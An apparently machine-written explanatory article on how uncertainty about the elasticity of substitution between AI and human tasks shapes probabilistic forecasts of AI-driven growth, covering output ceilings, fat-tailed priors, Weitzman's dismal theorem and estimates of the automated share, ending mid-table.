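# Uncertainty about the elasticity of substitution in probabilistic forecasts of AI-driven growth

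## How substitution and automation limit output

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input to production can replace another. It matters for forecasts of growth under artificial intelligence because AI will probably take over some kinds of work before others. If AI's work can easily substitute for the work people still do, output can keep growing as the supply of AI grows; otherwise, the remaining human work limits output, however much AI there is. Nobody knows what this elasticity would be in an economy with advanced AI, so some forecasters give it a probability distribution instead of a single number and run a growth model thousands of times with values drawn from that distribution. They do this partly to estimate how likely AI is to cause explosive growth, which in this literature usually means growth in world output above 30% a year.

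### An everyday case

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, is the percentage rise in the relative quantity of a good bought when its relative price falls by 1%. Food and other goods are poor substitutes, so when food becomes 1% cheaper relative to everything else a household buys, the household eats only a little more or a little better. If the quantity of food it buys relative to other goods rises by 0.5%, the elasticity of substitution between food and other goods is 0.5.

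Economists call two goods complements when σ is below one and substitutes when it is above one. If food and other goods are complements, households spend a smaller share of their income on food as it gets cheaper, because its price falls by more than the quantity rises. This is roughly what happened as food became plentiful, as Trammell and Korinek (2020) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models for AI. If the goods are substitutes, the cheaper one takes a growing share. When σ = 0, as with left and right shoes, extra units of one are useless without the other.

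### The production function

Forecasters apply the same idea to work. They model the economy as a very large number of equally important tasks and combine them into total output Y, using a function with the same elasticity of substitution σ between any two tasks. Y is the average of (task output)^ρ over all tasks, raised to the power 1/ρ. The substitution parameter ρ = (σ − 1)/σ is negative when tasks are complements, zero when σ = 1, and positive when tasks are substitutes.

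AI can perform a fraction α of the tasks, the automated share. It can supply an amount of work X, measured in units of human labour, so X = 2L means that AI can do as much work as twice the human workforce L. Within a task that AI can perform, a unit of AI work replaces a unit of human work exactly. The elasticity σ describes substitution between tasks, meaning how far more output on one task can make up for less output on another. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a richer version of this model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* to study past and future automation in the United States. They stress that tasks can be strong complements to each other even when AI perfectly replaces human work within them.

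Trammell and Korinek (2023), in the later version of their survey, show how the many tasks reduce to two inputs. AI spreads its work evenly over the tasks it can do, which gives each of them X/α. People spread theirs over the rest, which gives each of those L/(1 − α). Putting these amounts into the function gives

Y = [α (X/α)^ρ + (1 − α) (L/(1 − α))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

and collecting the powers of α, with 1 − ρ = 1/σ, gives the form that most of the forecasts use:

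Y = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With no automation (α = 0), the formula reduces to Y = L, so Y/L is the ratio of output to what people alone would produce.

The same function appears with different labels in other papers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) uses capital in place of the AI input and gives each input its own productivity term. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the function for the output of AI research instead of the whole economy. There, L is human researchers and X is the researcher-equivalents that a stock of computer chips can supply.

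### What happens as AI input grows

Let X grow without limit while α and L stay fixed. What happens to output depends on which side of one σ lies.

Below one, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so X raised to that power shrinks towards zero as X grows. The AI term drops out of the formula and only the human term is left:

Y → L (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

The output ceiling is the most that can be produced when AI input is unlimited but some tasks still need people. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that set this ceiling "weak links", because infinite output on the other tasks still leaves total output finite. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a person's desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still decide what to compute.

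Spending shifts away from the abundant input, as it did with food. If σ = 0.5, α = 0.5 and X = 100L, and each input earns what its last unit adds to output, AI performs half of all tasks but receives about 1% of total spending. The rest goes to human labor because it is the scarce input. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

At σ = 1 the function takes the Cobb-Douglas form, Y = (X/α)^α (L/(1 − α))^(1−α). Output has no ceiling, but each additional unit of AI input adds less. Output rises as X^α, so with half the tasks automated, a hundredfold increase in AI input raises output tenfold.

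When the elasticity of substitution σ is above one, human work becomes a negligible part of the total as AI input X grows. Output approaches α^(1/(σ−1)) X, at which point doubling AI input doubles output. But the multiplier on X can be very small. At σ = 1.1 and α = 0.5 it is 1/1,024, so output becomes proportional to AI input only once AI input is enormous.

The table gives the ceiling on output, as a multiple of L, when AI performs half of all tasks. It also gives the output calculated from the formula when AI input is a thousand times the human workforce.

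| σ | ρ | Output ceiling (× L) | Output when X = 1,000L (× L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 0.61 | −0.64 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 2/3 | −0.5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 0.83 | −0.20 | 59 | 20 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 1,024 | 33 |
| 1 | 0 | none | 63 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | none | 108 |

Several of these values come from forecasts. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of AI's effect on the world economy, has a default ρ of −0.65, or σ of about 0.61, and Tadepalli adopts 0.61 as a baseline. The upper end of the range in *GATE* is ρ = −0.2, or σ = 0.83 after rounding. The formula is so sensitive in this region that the rounding alone lowers the ceiling from 64 to 59. The value two thirds is Davidson's best guess in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), an influential early simulation of how fast AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it.

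The last column varies much less than the ceiling column. Output at a given finite X changes smoothly as σ passes through one, while its limit as X grows jumps. When σ is near one, output approaches that limit only at very large X. At σ = 0.9, AI would have to supply more than seven billion times the human workforce before output reached even half of its ceiling of 1,024. At σ = 2/3, six times the workforce is enough to reach half the ceiling. A high ceiling therefore means little unless the forecaster also has reason to expect a vast supply of AI.

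### Davidson's version of the ceiling

Davidson writes the largest possible effect of automating a fraction x of tasks as 1/(1 − x)^(1 + 1/(−ρ)). This is the same formula as the ceiling above, because −ρ = (1 − σ)/σ, which makes the exponent 1/(1 − σ). With ρ = −0.5 the exponent is 3, so output can rise at most about twofold if 20% of tasks are automated, eightfold if 50% are, and 64-fold if 75% are.

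Davidson's form separates the gain into two effects. The "1" in the exponent is the effect of workers moving to the tasks that AI hasn't taken over. When AI takes over half the tasks, the whole workforce can concentrate on the other half, and output doubles as long as AI keeps pace on its own half. The 1/(−ρ) is the effect of AI producing far more than that on the automated tasks. With unlimited AI on those tasks, Davidson's best guess allows a further fourfold gain, which brings the total to the eightfold gain in the table. As σ approaches zero, the second effect vanishes and only the doubling remains, because extra output on the automated tasks is useless without matching output on the others.

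For a given σ, each halving of the share of tasks left to people, 1 − α, multiplies the output ceiling by the same factor, shown in the table. At σ = 2/3, the ceiling rises 8-fold when the automated share goes from zero to half, and 8-fold again when it goes from half to three quarters.

### Conditions on the formula

The formula holds only if people move to the tasks that AI cannot perform. Davidson's simulations and the default setting in *GATE* let them move without delay. *GATE* also offers the opposite extreme, in which each worker can do only one task and cannot switch when AI takes it over. Human effort on the remaining tasks then never rises, and the ceiling falls to L (1 − α)^(−σ/(1−σ)), which is the original ceiling multiplied by 1 − α. Every figure in the ceiling column halves, and with 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling would drop to a tenth of the original. Actual labour markets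 presumably fall somewhere in between. The *GATE* paper describes the first setting as relatively aggressive and the second as extremely conservative.

AI input must also be plentiful enough that moving people back to automated tasks would not raise output. Trammell and Korinek state the condition as X/α ≥ L/(1 − α), meaning that each automated task gets at least as much work as each human one. Tadepalli rearranges this into a threshold for the automated share, α* = X/(L + X). If AI can supply nine times the work of the human workforce, the threshold is 0.9. Above the threshold, AI's work is spread so thinly that people return to some automated tasks until every task gets the same amount of work. Output is then L + X, whatever the elasticity.

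Tadepalli also proves that output cannot exceed the smaller of L + X and the ceiling. With σ = 0.83 and 95% of tasks automated, the ceiling is about 45 million times L, but an economy whose AI can do the work of nine human workforces produces only 10L.

The simple formula also leaves out buildings, machines and other capital. In *GATE*, the tasks combine into a single labour input, which then combines with capital in a Cobb-Douglas function where labour has a default exponent of 0.65. A 5.9-fold rise in the labour input would raise output only about 3.2-fold if the capital stock stayed the same. Output would rise the full 5.9-fold only after capital had grown by the same factor. The ceiling is therefore the level where output could settle, and how long output takes to reach it depends partly on investment.

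### Priors and Monte Carlo simulation

Economists have not measured σ closely enough to justify using a single value. Tadepalli notes that models of AI-driven growth usually set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, largely by borrowing estimates of how capital substitutes for labour. For AI research in particular, published estimates of the elasticity between computing power and research labour run from zero to above one. Across that range, the formula gives anything from a doubling of output to no ceiling at all. Using a distribution for σ lets a forecast reflect this uncertainty, which a single best guess would hide.

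A prior is the distribution a forecaster gives to an unknown quantity before using the data at hand. It can draw on earlier studies, judgement, or both. Tadepalli uses a simple distribution for σ, in which every value between 0 and 0.83 is equally likely.

A Monte Carlo simulation turns such distributions into a distribution for the result. A computer draws a random value for σ and for each of the other uncertain inputs, such as the automated share, then runs the model with these values and records the result. It repeats this many times with new draws. Davidson ran 10,000 simulations and Tadepalli 200,000. The forecaster can then read off a median, a range that contains most of the results, and the share of runs in which some event occurs, such as growth exceeding 30% a year.

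Suppose AI performs half of all tasks and a simulation draws σ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The ceilings on output are then about 2.4, 4 and 32 times L. The median ceiling is 4 times L, but the mean is nearly 13 times L, almost entirely because of the draw of 0.8.

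## Why a small chance of high substitutability dominates the average

With half the tasks automated, the ceiling on output rises from 8 times L at σ = 2/3 to about 10^30 times L at σ = 0.99. If the prior allows values of σ near one, the average includes extremely large ceilings and can be infinite even when every ceiling is finite. These calculations treat the automated share α as known. Forecasters are also unsure about α, which makes the effect stronger.

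### Why the mean ceiling is infinite

The ceiling, as a multiple of L, is (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), which equals exp(k/(1 − σ)), where k = ln(1/(1 − α)). The value of k is 0.69 when AI performs half of all tasks and 2.3 when it performs 90%.

If a prior gives any probability to σ of one or more, the mean ceiling is infinite at once, because those values have no ceiling. The less obvious case is a prior that lies entirely below one. Suppose its density is at least some small positive number c for every σ between 1 − d and 1. To find what this range adds to the mean ceiling, substitute v = 1/(1 − σ), which goes to infinity as σ approaches one. The range then contributes at least

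c ∫ e^(kv) / v² dv, from v = 1/d to infinity.

The numerator grows exponentially and the denominator only quadratically, so the integrand grows without limit and the integral is infinite. This holds whatever the size of c or α, provided AI performs some tasks.

If every σ between 0 and 1 is equally likely and half the tasks are automated, the median ceiling is only 4 times L. But there is a 5% chance that the ceiling exceeds a million times L, and a 2.5% chance that it exceeds a trillion times L. Squaring the multiple only halves the probability of exceeding it.

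For the mean to be finite, the density must shrink extremely fast as σ approaches one. Falling in proportion to a power of (1 − σ), even the hundredth, is not enough, because the ceiling grows exponentially in 1/(1 − σ). The density has to fall about as fast as the reciprocal of the ceiling, exp(−k/(1 − σ)). With half the tasks automated, that means falling by a factor of about a thousand at σ = 0.9 and a million at σ = 0.95. The requirement gets stricter as AI takes over more tasks. A density proportional to exp(−1/(1 − σ)) gives a finite mean ceiling when AI performs up to 63% of tasks and an infinite one above that.

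Forecasters can also keep the mean finite by cutting off the prior below one, but the mean then depends heavily on the cutoff. Tadepalli's prior, which stops at 0.83, gives a mean ceiling of 6.8 times L when half the tasks are automated, about twice the median of 3.3.

The average of a finite number of Monte Carlo draws is always finite, so a forecaster can miss that the true average is infinite. In 10,000 draws from the even prior between 0 and 1, the draw closest to 1 will typically be about 0.0001 away from it. Its ceiling is about 2^10,000 times L, a number with some 3,000 digits, and this one draw determines the average. Running the simulation again gives a very different average, while the median stays close to 4.

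### The average of log output

A growth rate is log output divided by time, so a forecaster who averages growth rates is averaging log output. The log of the ceiling is k/(1 − σ), which rises much more slowly than the ceiling itself as σ approaches one. Its mean is still infinite if the density of σ stays positive up to one, because the integral of 1/(1 − σ) grows like ln(1/(1 − σ)). But this divergence is very slow and easy to prevent, since the mean log is finite if the density falls in proportion to any positive power of (1 − σ).

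In simulations with the even prior, the average log ceiling typically rises from about 7.6 with 10,000 draws to 10.8 with a million, or about 1.6 for each tenfold increase in draws. A forecaster could easily mistake this slow drift for random noise, but would notice an average with thousands of digits.

### Finite AI input

The infinite results require unlimited AI input. With a finite amount, output cannot exceed Tadepalli's limit of L + X, even for elasticities above one. Output in this model is a generalised average of the work done on each task, and for any σ this is at most the ordinary average, L + X. Mean output is therefore finite whatever the prior on σ.

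If the prior rules out values of σ above one, a tighter limit applies. Output rises with σ, so it cannot exceed its value in the Cobb-Douglas case, σ = 1. With half the tasks automated, that value is 2√(XL), or 2,000L when AI input X is a million times the workforce L. Mean output then grows no faster than the square root of AI input.

When the elasticity is above one, output eventually becomes proportional to AI input. If the prior includes such values, mean output does too, because their probability stays fixed as AI input grows. How much the upper tail dominates the mean therefore depends on how much AI input the forecaster expects.

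### An example with three possible elasticities

Suppose AI performs half of all tasks and a forecaster gives 80% probability to σ = 2/3, 15% to σ = 0.9 and 5% to σ = 2. The first value is Davidson's best guess, and the last represents the possibility that the usual estimates are far too low.

With ρ = 0.5 and X = 1,000,000L, the output formula for σ = 2 gives 0.5 × (1,000 + 1)² L, or about 501,000L. The table shows output in each case and its contribution to the mean (output times probability).

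| σ | Probability | Output at X = 100L | Contribution to mean | Output at X = 1,000,000L | Contribution to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 80% | 6.6L | 5.3L | 8.0L | 6.4L |
| 0.9 | 15% | 14.9L | 2.2L | 177L | 27L |
| 2 | 5% | 60.5L | 3.0L | 501,000L | 25,050L |
| Mean | | | 10.6L | | 25,083L |

When AI input is 100 times the human workforce, the 5% case accounts for 29% of the mean. Its share reaches half at about 330 times the workforce and 99.9% at a million times. AI input equal to the workforce would have to double every year for 20 years to grow a millionfold.

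In the million-fold case, the forecaster's most confident beliefs have almost no effect on the mean. Lowering the most likely value of σ from 2/3 to 0.5 halves output in the case that has 80% of the probability, but lowers the mean of 25,083L by only 3.2L. Cutting the probability of σ = 2 from 5% to 2.5% and moving the difference to either of the other cases roughly halves the mean. Few forecasters could use evidence to justify choosing one of these two probabilities over the other.

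### Three meanings of "expected growth"

Suppose that output today is L, with no automation, and that AI input reaches a million times the workforce in 20 years. Dividing the log of the ratio of final to initial output by 20 gives annual log growth of 10.4% if σ = 2/3, 25.9% if σ = 0.9 and 65.6% if σ = 2. A forecaster could summarise these growth rates in at least three ways.

| Measure | X = 100L after 20 years | X = 1,000,000L after 20 years |
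|---|---|---|
| Median growth | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Mean growth | 10.6% | 15.5% |
| Growth of mean output | 11.8% | 50.6% |

Growth is as likely to exceed the median rate as to fall short of it. The median would be the same if output in the 5% case were a thousand times larger, so it indicates what will probably happen but gives little information about how extreme the alternatives are.

Mean growth is the probability-weighted average of the three growth rates. It is the natural summary for someone who values each doubling of output equally, however rich the economy is at the time. The growth of mean output comes from averaging output across the three cases first and then taking the growth rate. A government would need this number to calculate its expected tax revenue at a fixed tax rate. But growth of 51% happens in none of the three cases, and there is a 95% chance that growth will be 26%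 or less.

The growth of mean output is always at least as high as mean growth, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The gap is small when the possible outcomes are close together, as in the first column, and very large when they differ by factors of thousands.

The gap also depends on the horizon. *Valuation of natural capital under uncertain substitutability* (Gollier, 2018), a paper on pricing the services that nature provides, uses a general result about uncertain growth rates. If each possible rate stays constant over time, the growth rate of the mean starts at the average rate over very short periods and rises towards the highest possible rate over very long ones. For the three rates in the example, the mean would grow by 16% a year over one year, 51% a year over 20 years and 60% a year over 50 years, approaching 65.6% a year over longer periods,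 even though the forecaster's beliefs about growth would be the same in every case.

Reports of 15% and 51% "expected growth" from the same simulation can both be correct. The probability of explosive growth is another summary, but it can change sharply when a case is close to the threshold. The threshold of 30% growth a year corresponds to a log rate of 26.2%, so the σ = 0.9 case, at 25.9%, falls just short and the probability of explosive growth is 5%. If AI input reached 1.6 million times the workforce instead of 1 million, that case would pass the threshold and the probability would rise to 20%, although mean growth would barely change.

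### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Climate economists argued about a very similar problem more than a decade earlier. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked how much people today should pay to protect people in the future from a small chance of catastrophic warming. The answer depends on how valuable an extra unit of consumption will be to those future people, which is more if they are poorer.

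Under a standard assumption about preferences, one more unit of future consumption C has value C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If consumption growth is g = ln C, this value equals exp(−ηg), which grows exponentially as g becomes more negative. Its average is finite if growth follows a normal distribution with a known spread, because the tail probabilities shrink faster than exponentially.

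But people have to infer the spread from a limited number of observations, and averaging over the possible spreads turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has a fatter tail. The probability of a disaster then falls only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption still rises exponentially with its size. The average is therefore infinite for any finite amount of data.

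Weitzman then made the average finite by setting a minimum level of consumption. This minimum depends on a parameter similar to the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death. Here the parameter measures the value of civilisation or of life on Earth. His "dismal theorem" is that the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption grows without limit as this parameter grows. With the parameter at 1,000 times annual consumption and η = 2, society should be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life.

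Weitzman's argument uses almost the same mathematics as the output ceiling. Both involve averaging an exponential over a variable whose probabilities shrink only as a power. Weitzman derived the power from the limits of learning from data, while for the ceiling it comes from the formula, since any prior with positive density at σ = 1 gives v = 1/(1 − σ) a density that falls as 1/v². More data would thin Weitzman's tail, but not enough to make the average finite, whereas data on σ could in principle solve the problem completely by showing that σ is well below one.

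Weitzman expected critics to object that infinity is unrealistic and that a modeller can simply impose a limit. He replied that the result would then be a large number that depends on the limit, and that nobody knows how to choose the limit. The same problem arises in the AI example, where mean output is about 0.025X once AI input X is large, so doubling the assumed input doubles the mean. Limiting X makes the mean finite, but the result is still a forecast of X multiplied by a probability that is close to a guess.

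### The replies of Nordhaus and Pindyck

The climate economist William Nordhaus accepted that extreme outcomes matter but thought the dismal theorem's conditions too special to overturn ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) proposes a test. Suppose an analyst is writing rules on how close to an earthquake fault people may build. The analyst first ignores every earthquake rarer than once in a hundred years, then every one rarer than once in a thousand years, and so on. If the best rule settles down as the analyst includes rarer earthquakes, the tail may be important but the analysis still works. Nordhaus called this weak tail dominance. If the best rule never settles down, he called it strong tail dominance, which is the case the dismal theorem describes. In the AI example, mean output shows strong tail dominance when AI input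 is unlimited and, at most, weak tail dominance when it is finite.

Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail produces an infinite result only if risk aversion is high enough. In his simplified version, the probability of very low consumption falls as a power of consumption, and the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite only if risk aversion is at least one plus that power. Using ten-year declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he estimated the power at about 4.2 for all large declines and 2.4 for the most extreme ones. With a power of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which he considered higher than economists normally observe.

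This reply does little to ease the concern about σ. Nordhaus applied the power-law tail to the level of consumption, but the output ceiling has a power-law tail in its logarithm, as in Weitzman's model. The ceiling's tail is far fatter than the ones Nordhaus measured, because squaring the size of an outcome only halves the probability of one at least that large.

His second objection was that scientific evidence can put bounds on the uncertain quantity. He used 400,000 years of data from an Antarctic ice core to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C, which would rule out strong tail dominance. The counterpart for AI would be evidence that σ cannot come close to one, or a physical limit on how much work AI can supply. A limit on AI input is easier to defend, because computing hardware and electricity are finite, but a very high limit still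 leaves the mean heavily dependent on the upper tail.

Nordhaus and Pindyck both rejected the assumption that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus pointed out that it would require the world to spend $10 trillion on deflecting an asteroid however small the chance of a collision. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, set a maximum on the value of an extra unit and compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for warming. Both give roughly a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C, but the chance of warming above 10°C is 0.7% under the thin-tailed distribution and 4.1% under the fat-tailed one. Without a maximum, and with η = 2, the expected value of an extra unit is 13 times today's value under the thin-tailed distribution and infinite under the fat-tailed one. If the value reaches its maximum at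 any temperature up to nearly 10°C, the thin-tailed distribution gives the higher expected value, because it puts more probability on moderate warming.

Pindyck concluded that the whole distribution matters once the stakes have a limit, and that it is a mistake to ask only whether the tail is fat or thin. This applies to the AI example with X = 100L, where output cannot exceed 101L and the most likely case accounts for half of the mean.

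Weitzman's extreme outcomes make people very poor, so an extra unit of consumption is worth more in the cases that dominate the average. With AI, by contrast, high substitutability makes people very rich, so an extra unit is worth less in those cases. If η = 2 and everyone shares output equally, the uncertain prospect in the million-fold example is worth the same as a certain output of 9.9L, although its mean is 25,083L. If η = 1, so that each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, it is worth the same as a certain 22L. A very large mean therefore need not imply a very large expected benefit. This argument covers only the benefit of consuming more, not any risks that very fast growth might bring.

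Nordhaus also points out that the dismal theorem does not include policies, and that a tail can dominate an average without affecting the best decision. If asteroids could cause unlimited damage but nobody could stop the largest ones, the largest ones would not affect the choice of policy. Similarly, a government preparing for explosive growth may need to know whether the probability is 5% or 20%, but its plans would probably be the same whether output reached 500,000 or 5 million times today's level.

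In a later reply, Weitzman (2011) described himself as "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular formalism. Climate modellers nevertheless still remove infinities by technical means. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, describes a climate-economy model that keeps its expectations finite by replacing normally distributed productivity shocks with a limited set of values. That is a reasonable way to get a model to run, but it leaves open whether the results depend on the limits.

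### When low substitutability matters most

Gollier studied a case where low values of σ dominate the average, unlike the AI examples so far, where high values do. In his model, the economy produces a consumption good from economic capital and the services of nature, such as clean water, using the same kind of function as the AI forecasts. As the economy grows and nature does not, nature's services become scarce and their value rises. A 1% rise in consumption raises the value of a unit of these services by 1/σ per cent, so the value rises fastest when substitution is hardest.

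Gollier illustrates the effect with an economy whose consumption grows tenfold in a century. If 1/σ is known to be 1, the value of nature's services also grows tenfold. If 1/σ is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the value either stays the same or grows a hundredfold, for an average of about fiftyfold. The average of 1/σ is 1 in both cases, so uncertainty alone makes the expected future value about five times larger.

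Future growth is uncertain too. When substitution is hard, nature's services are most valuable in futures where people are already rich, and investors normally place a lower value on assets that pay off mainly in good times. Gollier proved that, despite this, spreading out the distribution of 1/σ without changing its average always raises the value of preserving nature.

He also found that if 1/σ follows a normal distribution, the value of a unit of nature's services delivered far enough in the future is infinite. The value grows with the exponential of (1/σ)² times the time horizon, while the normal density shrinks with the exponential of (1/σ)² times a constant, so beyond some horizon the value grows faster than the density shrinks. In a calibration that includes rare economic disasters, with 1/σ averaging 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, that horizon is 64 years. The normal distribution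 is a questionable choice because it gives about a 2% chance to negative values of 1/σ, which make no economic sense, but the upper tail alone would still make the value infinite. If 1/σ is bounded, the value is finite, and over very long horizons the discount rate depends on only one of the bounds.

Opposite ends of the distribution dominate in the two calculations because Gollier takes consumption growth as given, so σ affects only the price of the scarce input, whereas in the AI forecasts σ determines how much the economy grows.

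Both effects appear in the AI example for human labour, the scarce input. Suppose again that AI input is a million times the workforce and that each input earns what its last unit adds to output. Labour then receives 99.9% of income if σ = 2/3, 82% if σ = 0.9 and 0.1% if σ = 2. Its expected share is 92%, nearly all of it from the low-substitutability cases. Across the three cases, wages average 53 times their starting level and output averages 25,083 times its starting level, so dividing average wages by average output gives labour a share of only 0.2%.

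## Uncertainty about how much work is automated

The calculations so far have fixed the automated share α, usually at one half, but the output ceiling rises steeply as α approaches one. At σ = 2/3, the ceiling is 8 times L when AI performs half of all tasks, 1,000 times L when it performs 90%, and a million times L when it performs 99%. A small chance that AI will perform nearly all tasks can therefore dominate the mean, even if σ is known exactly and is well below one.

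### A Beta prior for the automated share

The Beta distribution is a standard choice for an unknown proportion. It has two parameters, a and b, a density proportional to α^(a−1) (1 − α)^(b−1), and a mean of a/(a + b). For a given a, a larger b lowers the probability that AI performs almost every task.

Multiplying this density by the ceiling, (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), gives a curve proportional to

α^(a−1) (1 − α)^(b − 1 − 1/(1−σ))

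and the mean ceiling is finite only if the area under this curve is finite. That requires the exponent on (1 − α) to be greater than −1, so b must exceed 1/(1 − σ).

If the automated share α follows a Beta(4, 4) distribution, its mean is one half and it has a 95% probability of lying between 18% and 82%. Its density is 140 α³ (1 − α)³. With σ = 2/3, the ceiling is (1 − α)^(−3) times L. Multiplying the two gives 140 α³ times L, which integrates to a mean ceiling of 35 times L, while the ceiling at the mean share is only 8 times L. Shares above 80% have a probability of 3.3% but contribute 59% of the mean ceiling. Shares above 90% have a probability of 0.3% and contribute about a third.

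| σ | Ceiling at α = 50% (× L) | Mean ceiling under Beta(4, 4) (× L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.61 | 5.9 | 16 |
| 2/3 | 8 | 35 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 77 |
| 0.74 | 14 | 697 |
| 0.75 | 16 | infinite |

A prior for σ that gives a finite mean ceiling when α is known can give an infinite one when α is uncertain. Tadepalli's prior for σ, which stops at 0.83, gives a mean ceiling of 6.8 times L when α is known to be one half. Combined with a Beta(4, 4) prior for α, it gives an infinite mean because it includes values of σ between 0.75 and 0.83. The mean would be finite only if b, the second Beta parameter, were at least 5.9. A uniform prior for α, Beta(1, 1), gives an infinite mean ceiling even at σ = 0.

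Averaging log output instead of output greatly reduces the problem. For any fixed σ below one, the mean log ceiling is finite under every Beta prior. With a Beta(4, 4) prior and σ = 2/3, it corresponds to a ceiling of 9.8L, not far above the median of 8L. Limited AI input also reduces the problem. If AI input is 100 times the workforce, mean output under the same assumptions is about 10.4L, compared with 6.6L when α is exactly one half.

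### The chance that AI can do everything

A Beta prior gives zero probability to α = 1 exactly, so a forecaster who thinks AI might one day perform every task has to add that possibility separately. Under full automation, no human tasks limit output, so it is L + X whatever the value of σ. Any positive probability of full automation therefore makes the mean ceiling infinite, just as any positive probability that σ is at least one does.

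With finite AI input, a probability p of full automation adds p(L + X) to mean output. In the example with three elasticities, a 5% chance of σ = 2 added about 0.025X, and a 2.5% chance of full automation would add about the same amount. A 2.5% chance of σ = 1.1 with half the tasks automated would add far less, because output in that case is eventually only about X/1,024.

A small chance of full automation can make mean output very large even if tasks are known to be strong complements. Suppose a forecaster is certain that σ = 0.3, so automating half of all tasks could raise output to at most 2.7L. If the forecaster also gives full automation a 1% chance and expects AI input to reach a million times the workforce, mean output is at least 10,000L.

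Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, study how full automation affects growth over time. In their model, machines are a form of capital, and the economy reinvests part of its output in more of them. Once machines do every task in producing goods, output is proportional to the capital stock and the growth rate keeps rising with technology. If machines also do every task in research, income becomes infinite in finite time. If the elasticity is below one, neither result holds while some of the relevant tasks still need people. If it is exactly one, automating a large enough fraction of those tasks can be enough.

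### The share by a given date and the share ever automated

"The automated share" can mean the share of tasks that AI performs by some date, such as 2035, or the share that it could ever perform. Forecasting growth over the next decade requires the first. The second sets the long-run ceiling and determines whether full automation is possible. The evidence for the two differs greatly in kind and quality.

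Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines of all kinds had taken over 33% of tasks in the American private business sector by 1950, 55% by 1975, 72% by 2000 and 81% by 2023. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks that people could in principle do, and then to judge how far machines did each one at successive dates. On these figures, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. They call the measurement "heroic". If the true rate were half as high, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people would drop from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

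Forecasts of AI usually start from the work people do today, so an α of 50% in such a forecast would mean half of the remaining 19%. The starting point does not affect the proportional gain in the ceiling, which depends only on how much the human share shrinks.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of AI on realistic work. The researchers gave 41 language models examples of more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and people with experience of the work rated the answers over 60,000 times. Across all models, 60% of the answers were good enough to use without edits and 27% were better than an average worker's. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate of the leading models rose from 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. If failures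 keep falling at that pace, the leading models will succeed on 88–97% of tasks by 2030, depending on task length. The paper describes this as an upper-bound scenario, since progress might slow.

The share of tasks automated can be lower than the success rate, because if nobody can tell in advance which answers are wrong, someone has to check them all, and checking is a task too. The study also covers only tasks that have a substantial text component and on which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. If the 2030 range applied to all work, people would keep 3–12% of tasks, and at σ = 2/3 the ceiling would lie between about 580 and 37,000 times L. If instead these tasks make up 34% of all work, which is the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett's estimate of the share of tasks that people can do remotely, and people keep everything else, AI would perform 30–33% of tasks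 and the ceiling would be about 3 times L at either end of the range. The ceiling therefore depends much more on how much of the work outside the sample is automated than on the uncertainty about the work inside it.

Estimates of the share of work that AI could ever perform rely mostly on judgement. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026), which models whether rapid AI adoption could cause a financial crisis, assumes a long-run share of 40–80%. The range draws on two older studies. Eloundou and colleagues (2023) estimated that 47–56% of tasks had at least half of their subtasks exposed to the language models of the time, and Frey and Osborne (2017) put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation over an unspecified period. Chen's range is probably too low for the long run, because neither figure is a limit on what AI could eventually do.

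Chen also distinguishes between what AI can do and what firms will use it for. Because of liability and the cost of checking and integrating AI's work, firms in the model eventually automate only 80% of the tasks that AI can perform. If AI can perform 60% of tasks, the midpoint, firms automate 48%. At σ = 2/3, this lowers the ceiling from 16 to 7 times L.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) are much more optimistic about automation in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of arguments for and against explosive growth. They ask what share of tasks people would value only if other people did them, as with chess tournaments and perhaps therapy, and consider 5–10% realistic. They base this on judgement rather than measurement, and acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that they lack good information about what share to expect. They regard 25% as pessimistic, but more plausible if AI is hard to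 make reliable.

The table shows the result of the ceiling formula for each of these shares. The last row comes from a simulation in which Jones and Tonetti assume, for illustration, that 3% of tasks always need people.

| Source | Tasks left to people | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 (× L) | Ceiling at σ = 2/3 (× L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, low end | 60% | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Chen, high end | 20% | 25 | 125 |
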